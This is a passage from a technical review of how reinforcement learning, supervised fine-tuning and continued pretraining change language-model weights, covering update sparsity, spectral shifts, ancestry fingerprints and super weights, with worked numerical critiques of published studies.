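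If rounding hides the changes, higher precision should reveal them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran an experiment with training entirely in 32-bit precision. Miahi and Belilovsky write that this eliminated the sparsity, while Zhu and colleagues write that the sparsity mostly vanished and that task performance did not improve. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in their own experiment, most of the sparsity also disappeared. An RL update that looks sparse in a BF16 file can therefore look dense in a 32-bit one.

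### Does the pretrained model decide which weights change?

Mukherjee and colleagues divided the weights in the PRIME run into 72% that training never updated, 8% whose updates cancelled out and 20% that ended with different values. They compared saved checkpoints, so they could not tell a zero gradient from an update lost to rounding. Sparse gradients are unlikely to explain the 72%, because nearly all gradients were nonzero in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

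Their result on training data holds up better. When the training examples were correct answers sampled from the model itself, even supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged. So an inspector can't tell whether an update is sparse from whether the developer calls the stage RL or SFT. Learning rates may explain part of the usual difference between RL and SFT, since RL tends to use smaller ones. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

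Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that it cannot fully explain the sparsity. Their training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so small steps could add up everywhere. In their view, each RL step stays close to the current model's behaviour, and the structure of the pretrained weights keeps it away from the strongest singular directions. Rounding then hides the changes where they are tiny.

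Their main evidence is that different runs change the same weights. They compared five RL models that had the same starting point but different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also formed visible bands along rows or columns. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar overlap between two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed. Of the weights that one run changed, the other also changed 60.5%, compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

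However, rounding alone can produce such an overlap. Suppose every weight of the reference matrix starts at a BF16 value and takes 1,200 steps of 0.000001, each up or down at random. One of the runs by Zhu and colleagues had the same number of steps, with four optimiser updates in each of 300 training steps. A weight typically ends up about 0.000035 from where it started. That is enough to change the stored value of most small weights but few large ones, and about 64% of all weights keep their stored values.

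Two such runs would share about 63% of their changed weights, compared with 36% by chance, because small weights change easily in both. This happens even though nothing steers either run toward particular weights. The figures for the two DPO runs are similar, although the match may be partly a coincidence because the settings differ. An overlap above chance is therefore evidence of steering only if the comparison accounts for the size of the weights.

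Zhu and colleagues also tested the role of the pretrained structure directly. They transformed the weights in two layers of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights without changing what the layers computed, for example by rotating the value and output matrices so that the rotations cancelled out. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high in the others. This shows that the overlap depends on the individual weights and not only on what the layer computes. But a rotation also moves the small weights to new positions, so the overlap would also disappear if the rounding explanation were correct.

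Another experiment restricted which weights RL could train. Training only small weights and those outside the strongest singular directions, about 70% of the total, closely tracked the run that trained all weights. Training only the half most closely tied to the strongest directions worked worst. This fits the steering explanation, but the second group probably contains more large weights, and BF16 hides more of the changes to large weights during training too.

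Rounding explains why so many stored values stay exactly the same. The evidence for steering is weaker, though rounding would not easily explain the bands unless whole rows or columns contain unusually small weights. Comparing the changed weights with others of the same size, or repeating the overlap measurements in 32-bit precision, would help settle the question.

### Full rank and one useful direction

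It is not very surprising that RL updates have nearly full rank. Earlier sections showed that changing about 0.2% of the entries at random is enough to produce a full-rank update, and so is rounding a low-rank update to BF16.

Suppose RL changes every entry of the reference matrix by 0.000024, up or down, in a rank-one pattern. This update has a single nonzero singular value of 0.1. After rounding to BF16, only the 30% of weights with magnitudes below about 0.0078 change. The stored update is sparse and almost certainly has full rank. Its largest singular value is about 0.036 and still corresponds to the original direction, while none of the others exceeds about 0.002.

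Rank counts all 4096 of these singular values equally. Energy, the sum of their squares, gives more weight to the large ones, but thousands of small values still add up. In this example, the original direction holds only about 30% of the energy, and reaching 95% would take roughly 2,300 directions. Neither measure would show that RL had made a rank-one change. Detecting it requires looking at the largest singular value separately or testing which directions affect the model's performance.

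Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, decomposed each update matrix and added only its strongest singular direction to the original model. Across eight models and seven training algorithms, this recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, the reduced version of one RL model matched the accuracy of the full version. The same procedure retained only 2.5% of the full model's accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and 62% after direct preference optimization.

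But before adding the direction, Cai and colleagues scaled it up until its norm equalled that of the whole update. In one RL model, the strongest direction accounted for 19.3% of the update's norm (about 4% of its energy), so the scaling made it about five times as strong. Performance peaked at about 0.7 times the full norm, which is more than three times the direction's original strength. The experiment shows that one amplified direction per matrix is enough for the mathematics gain, but not that this direction produces most of the gain in the actual RL model, where it is much weaker. Several of the next-strongest directions also improved reasoning when added on their own.

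In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) interrupted RL every ten steps and kept only the strongest direction of each accumulated update. The model earned lower rewards on its training problems but did almost as well on the test problems. They conclude that the other directions partly overfit the training rewards.

Those directions hold almost all of the energy. Ye and colleagues argue that they are more than noise, partly because the update's singular values drop quickly at first and then decline almost linearly. But random noise has a similar spectrum. The singular values of the reference matrix, which is entirely random, fall from 2.56 to 1.63 over the first quarter of the list and then by 0.5 to 0.6 in each further quarter.

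Their other reason is that models usually got worse at other tasks when only the strongest direction remained. One RL model based on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2 to 74.6 on a test of following instructions and from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety test. This is better evidence, but the procedure again amplified the remaining direction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model from which this one was trained, scored 78.7 and 78.3 on the same tests. Removing useful directions would at worst undo what RL had added, so a fall below the starting model's scores suggests that the amplified direction caused some of the decline.

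In some robot models, RL updates to certain matrices do have most of their energy in a few directions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Park et al., 2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. These models generate a movement by removing noise from a random starting point in stages, and a small set of matrices, the timestep modules, receives only the current stage as input. In one family of models, 6 to 30 directions held 95% of the energy of the RL updates to these matrices, compared with 250 to 650 for the updates from training on demonstrations.

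These RL updates appear to be low-rank because the matrices received few different inputs, not because of the reward. RL used only a handful of fixed stages, while ordinary training on demonstrations used the whole continuous range. When Oh and colleagues trained on demonstrations with the same few stages, the updates were also low-rank. RL updates still needed many directions in the attention matrices and the other large matrices, which receive far more varied inputs and are the closer counterpart to the matrices in a language model.

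An ordinary RL release contains the whole update, even if only one direction per matrix is useful, so an inspector has to use the update's size to limit what it could have changed. The interlacing limit for rank one would apply if the developer had released the original model plus a single direction per matrix. In the random-step example above, the update has a Frobenius norm of about 0.14 before rounding, or 0.17% of the norm of the reference matrix.

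Anyone with the weights from before and after RL can calculate the norm of the stored update. Someone with only a count of unchanged weights can infer that each unchanged weight near 0.02 ended within about 0.00006 of its starting value, but can't put a limit on how far the other weights moved.

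## How far the spectrum moves under reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Comparing the weights before and after a training stage also shows how far the spectrum moved. Published figures range from less than 0.001% of a matrix's norm after one RL run to about 40% for one type of matrix after supervised fine-tuning. The size of the update and how closely it aligns with the matrix's existing singular vectors explain this range better than the training stage does.

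### Two ways to express the shift

Both common measures start from the root of the summed squared shifts. Dividing it by the Frobenius norm of the old matrix gives the shift relative to the base:

δ = √Σ(σ′ᵢ − σᵢ)² / ‖W‖_F.

Dividing it by the Frobenius norm of the update gives the shift relative to the update:

ρ = √Σ(σ′ᵢ − σᵢ)² / ‖ΔW‖_F.

The first measure is how far the spectrum moved, and the second is how much of the update went into moving it. Mirsky's bound implies that ρ lies between 0 and 1. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the numerator is the distance from the new matrix to the nearest matrix with the old singular values.

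For the small matrix used earlier, the rank-one update gives δ = 44% and ρ = 99%, because almost all of the update went into the largest singular value. Multiplying a matrix by 1.1 gives δ = 10% and ρ = 100%. An update that only rotates the singular vectors gives zero for both, however large it is. Someone who has only the finished model can't calculate δ or ρ.

### Measured shifts after RL and SFT

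Zhu and colleagues made three comparisons in *The Path Not Taken*. For Qwen3-8B, they followed a standard pipeline of SFT then RL. For Qwen3-14B, SFT and RL started separately from the same base model and reached similar scores on mathematics. The third comparison used a model with 1.5 billion weights that went through more than 3,000 steps of RL. Besides δ, they measured principal angles, which show how far the space spanned by the strongest singular vectors has turned.

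In all three cases, RL rotated this space only slightly and left the singular values nearly identical, while SFT caused clearly larger rotations and shifts. The spectra also stayed nearly the same in six models trained with RL on agent tasks such as web research and software engineering, and in two models trained on human preferences.

*ISO*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measures the contrast across two stages of training one model. SFT turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and more than 3,000 RL updates then turned that model into Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. RL shifted the spectra by about 0.01% of the base norm, and SFT by 100 to 1,000 times as much. Relative to the norm of the update, the average shift was about 2% for RL and 32% for SFT.

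Dividing δ by ρ gives a rough estimate of the size of each update, about 0.5% of the base norm for RL and between 3% and 30% for SFT. SFT therefore moved the weights perhaps 6 to 60 times as far as RL. It also shifted the singular values 16 times as much per unit of movement.

In the reference matrix, where the median singular value is 1.034, a shift of 0.01% of the norm is a root-mean-square change of 0.00013 per singular value. Supervised fine-tuning shifts the spectrum by 1% to 10%, or 0.013 to 0.13 per value. An inspector could easily overlook a change of 0.00013, but a change of 0.13 would be hard to miss.

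A spectrum could shift during training and return by the end. Zhu, Cong and colleagues checked for this in a separate RL run on Qwen3-4B-Base, using checkpoints from every ten updates up to update 190. The average shift never exceeded 0.002% of the base norm and stayed near 1.6% of the update's norm.

In the 1.5-billion-weight comparison, SFT and RL started from different models. A second comparison avoids this problem by using two public descendants of Qwen2.5-14B. RL shifted the spectra by about 0.0006% of the base norm, while SFT on examples distilled from another model shifted them by about 1% for most types of matrix and about 40% for the attention-output matrices. The training data and settings still differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

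### Does RL need the shift?

Zhu, Cong and colleagues tested whether the small shift in singular values after RL matters. They restored the original singular values in the RL-trained model but kept its singular vectors, and most of the gains survived. When they instead put the new singular values into the original model, its performance hardly changed.

These two results are less informative than they look, because restoring the old spectrum moves each matrix by the numerator of ρ, which is only 2% or 3% of the length of the RL update. The restored model is therefore almost the same as the RL-trained one, and the reverse test produces a model almost the same as the starting one.

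In a third, more convincing experiment, the team trained only the singular vectors and kept the singular values fixed at their starting values. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this method needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that the standard AdamW optimiser reached in 400, and it was 2.2 percentage points ahead after 400. Training only the singular values brought limited gains, although this version had far fewer parameters to adjust. RL can therefore improve a model without changing its spectrum, so an unchanged spectrum is not evidence that a developer skipped RL.

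The singular vectors do have to change. Researchers took a robot-control model that had gone through two stages of RL and tried to reconstruct its final matrices, truncated to 90% of full rank. When they kept the old singular values but allowed new singular vectors, they could not explain a median of 1.8% of the change. That rose to 87% when they kept the old input and output spaces, even though they could freely recombine directions within them.

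### What a random update would do

A random update has nearly the same ratio as RL, which a counting argument explains, so the 2% figure does not by itself show that RL specifically avoids changing the singular values.

To first order, the i-th singular value changes by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are its output and input singular vectors. Now express the whole update in terms of the old singular vectors:

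H = UᵀΔWV.

H has the same Frobenius norm as ΔW. Its n diagonal entries are the first-order changes in the singular values, and the other n² − n entries mainly rotate the singular vectors. For example, in a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.01 to the 2 raises the larger singular value by 0.01, but adding 0.01 to the upper right entry instead raises it by only 0.00003.

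A random update favours no entry of H, so the diagonal receives on average n/n² = 1/n of the energy. Taking the square root gives

ρ ≈ 1/√n,

which for n = 4096 is 1/64, or 1.6%. For a rectangular matrix, n is the longer side. The matrices of the 1.5-billion-weight model have longer sides between 1,536 and 8,960, for which the formula gives 2.6% to 1.1%. For Qwen3-4B, the range is 2.0% to 1.0%. The measured averages of 2% and 1.6% fall inside these ranges.

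The formula fails for larger updates. When an update is unrelated to the matrix, the new Frobenius norm is about √(‖W‖_F² + ‖ΔW‖_F²), so the singular values must also grow. On the reference matrix, this growth exceeds the effect described by the formula once the update's norm is more than about 3% of the base norm. The table compares a random update with one that changes only the singular values, such as a uniform rescaling.

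| Size of the update, relative to the base norm | Spectral shift, random update | Spectral shift, rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | about 0.003% | 0.17% |
| 1% | about 0.016% | 1% |
| 10% | about 0.5% | 10% |
| 46% | about 10% | 46% |

The first row is the random-step example from the previous section, and its shift is close to the one measured for Qwen3-4B. A small update in a space with millions of dimensions therefore explains most of the spectrum's stability under RL.

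Zhu, Cong and colleagues built the same correction into a statistic, κ, the share of the update's energy on the diagonal of H divided by the share expected from a random update. A random update has κ = 1 on average. If only the singular values of an n × n matrix change, κ = n.

| Model and stage | Shift relative to the base norm | κ, averages for the types of matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-weight model, RL | about 0.01% | 1.02 to 1.35 |
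| 1.5-billion-weight model, SFT | 100 to 1,000 times as much | 89 to 1,364 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RL | about 0.0006% | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | about 1%, but 40% for attention output | 117 to 4,810 |

By this measure, RL puts a slightly larger share of its update into the singular values than a random update does. SFT is the unusual case, and the size of its update alone does not explain why. The highest κ, 4,810, is for the attention-output matrices of the 14-billion-weight model, which are 5,120 wide. About 94% of that update's energy therefore went into the singular values, so SFT came close to a pure rescaling of these matrices.

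He and Cao (2025) had found the same thing by a different method in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*. They divided each singular value after training by the singular value of the same rank before training. For instruction tuning and for SFT on long reasoning examples, this ratio was nearly constant across the main singular values and across layers. In the models trained on reasoning examples, the attention-output matrices had a higher ratio than the other matrices. Their main example is the same SFT step that *ISO* measures in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

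Weight decay may explain part of this pattern. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink every weight by about 1%, which changes only the singular values. Weight decay can't explain why the attention-output matrices behave differently, since it normally shrinks all the large matrices at the same rate.

### The three-gate explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the stable spectrum through what they call three gates. The first limits each step. RL methods keep the new model close to the current one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their answer probabilities. Some add an explicit penalty, and others only clip large changes in probability, which has a similar effect when steps are small. If K is the limit on the divergence and μ the lowest curvature along the update, the weights can move by at most about

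√(2K/μ).

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which is supposed to steer the permitted step away from the strongest singular directions and into low-curvature directions. The third gate is BF16 rounding.

The first gate plausibly explains why updates are small, but its bound covers only a single step, and 3,000 steps in a consistent direction could move the weights 3,000 times as far. The bound is also weak in directions where changing the weights barely affects the model, because μ is then close to zero. The experiments on intrinsic dimension suggest that large models have a great many such directions.

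The mathematical support for the second gate consists of Weyl's and Mirsky's bounds and a theorem by Wedin. Under Wedin's theorem, the top k singular vectors rotate by an angle whose sine is at most the spectral norm of the update divided by the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th singular values. All three results hold for any update of a given size, including an SFT update or random noise, so they show that a small update preserves the spectrum but not that anything steers the update.

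The κ values are evidence against strong steering, at least as an explanation of the singular values. *ISO* accordingly describes the closeness of the spectra as an observation and finds no strong preference behind it. But κ is an average over all singular directions, so in a matrix with 1,536 of them, an update that completely avoided the top 50 would lower κ by only about 3%. RL may still avoid the strongest directions, as Zhu and colleagues argue from the positions of the changed weights, but this would hardly be visible in the spectrum as a whole. Comparing RL and SFT updates of equal size would be a better test than comparing models with equal scores.

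### Why studies of fine-tuning disagree

SFT does not always distort the spectrum. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B, first with SFT and then with RL. One task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. They tested the models with picture cards worth 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. Accuracy under these altered rules peaked early in SFT and then fell, and RL recovered part of the loss. The singular values stayed essentially constant throughout both stages, while the losses and recoveries coincided with rotations of the singular vectors.

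*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same stability for query, key and value matrices. It also measures the angles between singular vectors of equal rank before and after training. These were about 25 to 30 degrees for the vectors with the largest singular values and approached 90 degrees in the tail, with nearly identical curves for SFT and RL. Even a tiny update can produce the large angles in the tail, because neighbouring singular values in the reference matrix are on average only 0.0006 apart, which lets their vectors mix thoroughly.

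Two things may reconcile these results with the distortion that Zhu and colleagues found. Training on a card game may move the weights much less than training on long reasoning examples. Both papers also judge stability partly from plots of the spectrum before and after training, where a uniform change of 1%, which is 100 times the shift *ISO* measures for RL, would be practically invisible.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning preserves the structure of a matrix better than LoRA does. They measured this by counting intruder dimensions, which a uniform rescaling of the singular values does not create, so their finding is compatible with such a rescaling.

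The weight updates also differ in size. Scaled to the reference matrix, the updates from the full fine-tunes that Xie and Alanwar measured are at most about 0.2% of the base norm, which is closer to *ISO*'s estimate for RL than to the 3% to 30% for SFT. The finding that a short full fine-tune "preserves" a model's structure is therefore consistent with the finding that a long distillation "distorts" it. Shuttleworth and colleagues' one exception, full fine-tuning on code, is also consistent with this difference in size.

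Another disagreement is about which singular values change. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on about 170,000 examples of commonsense reasoning. In their plots, the top singular values grew and the others stayed largely the same. He and Cao's constant ratio can also produce such a plot. If every singular value grows by 2%, a value of 25.6 rises by 0.5 and a value of 1 by only 0.02, which is too little to see on the same axis.

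Rescaling can't explain why old and new singular vectors of the same rank were nearly perpendicular at the top of the spectrum but closely aligned further down. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* reports the opposite order, with better alignment at the top, as Wedin's theorem would suggest, since the gaps between singular values are usually widest there. Part of the explanation could be that two top directions swapped ranks, because vectors compared by rank would then look completely different even though both directions are still present. Alternatively, the update may have been strong in a few directions and weak elsewhere. The ratio of each new singular value to the old one, together with the norm of the update, would distinguish these cases better than a plot of the spectrum.

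*Small Singular Values Matter*, the 2024 study of Pythia checkpoints mentioned earlier, argues that removing small singular values from a fine-tuned model damages its abilities. This concerns how much the model depends on those values rather than how far fine-tuning moved them. A singular value can stay the same while its vectors turn towards something useful, so this result and the previous one can both be true, even though they seem to conflict.

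### Drift over longer training

Studies of model ancestry, which test whether one model descends from another, can help show how larger amounts of training change the spectrum. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) compute a fingerprint from the query and key matrices of the first eight layers. They multiply the two matrices in each layer in two orders, so that certain deliberate attempts to disguise a model do not affect the fingerprint. From one product they take the 256 largest singular values, and from the other the 256 largest eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a square matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. To compare two models, they scale each list, as a vector, to length 1 and add up the absolute differences. They count a distance below 24 as evidence of common descent.

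| Model | Ancestor | Further training | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | Llama-2-7B | 1.8 billion tokens | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | instruction tuning | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-7B | chat tuning | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-finance-7B | Llama-2-7B | 5 million tokens | 0.85 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | 13 billion tokens | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on reasoning examples | 4.79 |
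| CodeLlama-7B | Llama-2-7B | 500 billion tokens | 12.66 |
| Llemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | 700 billion tokens | 12.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | large-scale training on code | 20.98 |

Mistral-7B, the unrelated model closest to Llama-2-7B, was at a distance of 34.5. On a separate benchmark of 65 models from seven families, the method was right 99.6% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on that benchmark.

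How far the spectrum moves is only loosely related to the number of training tokens. WizardMath was trained on 360 times as many tokens as the finance model, but its spectrum moved about half as far. Llemma continues from CodeLlama, and its additional 200 billion tokens moved the spectrum almost no further. Learning rate, data and training method evidently matter as much as the number of tokens, so an inspector can't estimate that number from the distance without knowing them.

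The shift in the spectrum follows the size of the update more closely. In the eight layers, the updates to the query and key matrices had spectral norms of 0.4 to 1.05 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 6.1 to 16.3 for CodeLlama. Layer by layer, the CodeLlama updates were 12 to 20 times as large, and its fingerprint distance was 15 times as large. By Weyl's bound, no singular value of those matrices can have moved by more than 1.05 in the chat model. For CodeLlama, the bound is too loose to rule out much, because the largest update has a spectral norm more than six times the largest singular value of the reference matrix.

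For the matrix products in the fingerprint, Weyl's bound allows each of the 256 singular values to move by up to the spectral norm of the update. In both models, their total movement was only 0.4% to 2.5% of the total allowed. The spectral norm therefore gives the inspector a reliable upper limit, but a poor estimate of how far a typical singular value moved.

Much of CodeLlama's drift was a change of scale. In its third layer, the raw singular values moved more than four times as far as in the first, yet after scaling to length 1 the difference was only a quarter as large. He and Cao, however, found no regular pattern in the ratios of singular values between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which differ in their pretraining data. If this holds more widely, an irregular change could distinguish long continued pretraining from ordinary fine-tuning, where the change would be uniform, but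 one pair of models is not enough to establish that.

### Telling an ancestor from a training dose

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) show that a statistic can reveal whether two models share a base while barely reflecting how much later training they had. For each type of matrix, they list the Frobenius norms from the first layer to the last and correlate the two models' lists. Among the more than 110 pairs they studied, those with a shared base had correlations of about 0.997 to 1.000, whether the later training was an official instruction-tuning run or a small experiment.

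They then measured how well the spaces of the top 256 output singular vectors still matched in the worst-matching directions and layers, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on 10% of Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, gave 0.976. With 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, the score fell to 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889. The official instruction-tuned version scored 0.814, and the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208. The correlation of norms stayed at 0.998 or above for all the Alpaca models.

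Singular vectors therefore seem to reflect the amount of fine-tuning in cases where the norms do not. But computing the score requires the base model, and the result also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Chen and colleagues applied three methods to the same model with the same data, PPO mainly disturbed the query matrices, a form of SFT on the model's best answers mainly disturbed the feed-forward layers, and DPO disturbed little.

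The tail exponent is similarly stable. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1 with Tulu-3, an extensively post-trained version. The exponent was about 2.85 for both and clearly different for Llama-2. They always fit the upper half of the squared singular values, which avoids the jumping cutoff described earlier but also makes the exponent less sensitive to changes in a few values. On a 4096-wide matrix, raising 16 of these values tenfold would lower an exponent of 2.85 only to about 2.79.

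*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about long training. It compares models by the standard deviations of the attention matrices in each layer. Known descendants of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly the same pattern as their ancestors. The patterns of Qwen2.5-14B and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored 0.3 to 0.7. Yoon and colleagues conclude that Pangu descends from the Qwen model and that the pattern survived 13 trillion tokens of further training.

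This last step is circular, because it infers descent from the similarity and then uses that descent to show that the similarity survives. Chen and colleagues also found that the statistic's scores for independently trained models overlap with those for models of different sizes from the same series, so it is less specific than it appears. The known descendants are sound evidence that the similarity survives ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't include models trained on trillions of further tokens.

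An ancestry test can also tolerate drift that would ruin an estimate of training compute, because it only has to tell descendants from unrelated models, not a shorter run from a longer one with the same recipe. CodeLlama was trained from Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the 2 trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. This moved its fingerprint more than a third of the way to the nearest unrelated model, but the test still easily identified its ancestor.

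Ancestry tests are stable partly because they don't depend on the scale of the weights. If a fine-tune made every weight 10% larger, the *SELF* distance, the correlation of norms, the pattern of standard deviations and the tail exponent would all stay the same, but an inspector who estimates training length from the norms would get a different estimate. A developer therefore can't use a successful ancestry test to prove that fine-tuning didn't change the norms.

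## Outlier features that depend on a few weights

Interlacing limits how far the median singular value can move because thousands of other values surround it. But a maximum, a kurtosis or a single large activation can depend on a handful of weights, or even one, so a rank-one update that changes a single weight can in principle alter these statistics. In practice, ordinary fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's outliers where they were, and experiments suggest this is because the model usually stops working without them.

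### Kurtosis before and after one large entry

In an earlier example, setting one entry of the reference matrix to 2 raised the kurtosis of the entries from 3 to about 9. More generally, an entry of t standard deviations adds t⁴/N to the average fourth power, measured in units of the standard deviation, where N = 16.8 million is the number of entries. The variance hardly changes, so

kurtosis ≈ 3 + t⁴/N.

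The fourth root of N is 64, so a single entry of 64 standard deviations, or 1.28, raises the kurtosis from 3 to 4. This change is also a rank-one update with a strength of about 1.28, so the threshold formula from the section on low-rank updates gives its effect on the largest singular value.

| Value of the entry | Kurtosis | Largest singular value | Rise in the Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
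| 0.11 | 3.00 | 2.56 | less than 0.001% |
| 0.83 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 0.005% |
| 1.28 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 2.82 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 234 | 5.33 | 0.19% |

An entry of 0.11 is about the largest expected by chance. The value 0.83 is the size of the largest weights in the language model OLMo-1B, according to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026). In every row, the median singular value moves by at most one place in the ranking.

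An inspector can check whether a few weights cause the high kurtosis by recomputing it without, say, the 100 largest entries. In the example with one entry of 2, the kurtosis falls from 9 back to 3, so a light update could have caused the excess. If the kurtosis stays high, many more entries must be extreme.

### From one weight to attention on one token

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. In most current models, the feed-forward block multiplies its input by two matrices, the gate and up-projections, and combines the two results entry by entry. A third matrix, the down-projection, turns the product into the block's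 output.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how large weights in Llama 2 7B lead to extreme activations. In one early feed-forward block, a few entries of the down-projection are unusually large, and the matching rows of the gate and up-projections are almost parallel. Let s be the direction that these rows share and h the block's input for some token. Both factors in the product then grow with the projection of h onto s, so the output in the affected dimension is approximately

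λ(s·h)²,

where λ is a large constant. Doubling the projection quadruples the output.

The first token of a text almost always points in this direction. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear transformation to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced extreme values when placed first.

Later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values, called massive activations, stay in the residual stream until a block near the end adds values that cancel them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations they plotted at one layer of LLaMA2-7B. The two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical value was about 0.2.

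The model then normalizes the token's vector before each block, dividing it by its root mean square, which is about 46 here. The two extreme values become 55 and −33, and a typical value shrinks to 0.004. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same input for this token whatever word it stands for.

An attention head distributes a total weight of one over the available tokens. The nearly constant token gives many heads a fixed place to put weight that is not useful elsewhere. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), sink tokens also had small value vectors, which are what a head copies to other tokens, so attending to them adds little.

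### Weights, activations and normalization gains

An inspector can find outlying weights by reading the file, but has to run the model on text to find outlying activations. These can be massive activations, each a single number at one token, or outlier features in the narrower sense, which are dimensions with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its values exceeded 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations.

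Normalization layers also have outliers. After dividing by the root mean square, they multiply each dimension by a learned number called a gain. Earlier studies found a few extreme gains in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, and setting them to zero ruined both models. The outlying gain in LLaMA2-13B is in dimension 2100, which also has a massive activation.

The limits on singular values apply to matrices, so they do not cover gains, which form a vector. LoRA normally leaves gains unchanged, and RL hardly changes them. However, a developer can multiply the gains into the next weight matrix without changing the model's output. Doing this with a gain of 10 in one dimension would raise the reference matrix's largest singular value from 2.56 to about 12.9. An inspector comparing two models therefore has to check that both store their gains the same way.

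### One weight among seven billion

A super weight is a single weight whose removal badly damages the model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in an early down-projection of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other outlying weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

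Removing the super weight also reduced the massive activation by 75%. This removal is a rank-one update that changes one entry, so an update can be both low-rank and sparse and still shrink a massive activation. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight at zero recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss must have come through the weight's effect on other tokens.

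The super weight of Llama 2 7B writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions in which Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations. Yu and colleagues located the weight by looking for spikes in the input and output of each down-projection. No model they examined had more than six super weights.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at known super-weight positions. In five others, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, they instead removed the two largest weights and saw no measurable effect. These models may still have super weights elsewhere.

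The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20. Removing one such entry from the reference matrix would lower its kurtosis from about 3.8 to 3. The weights behind the kurtosis and the largest entry may be dispensable, so the model's dependence on its massive activations does not guarantee that an update will leave these statistics unchanged.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

The early evidence on fine-tuning comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared LLaMA2 and Mistral models with their instruction-tuned versions and found massive activations in largely the same positions and of the same size. Mixtral-8x7B was a partial exception because its massive activations disappeared from newline tokens after tuning. An and colleagues found the same stability in the weight and activation outliers of LLaMA2 and Mistral-7B, although attention to the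 sinks weakened slightly in Mistral-7B. The super weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct also kept their coordinates.

These three studies examined mostly the same few models, and the two that compared sizes relied on plots, which could hide moderate changes.

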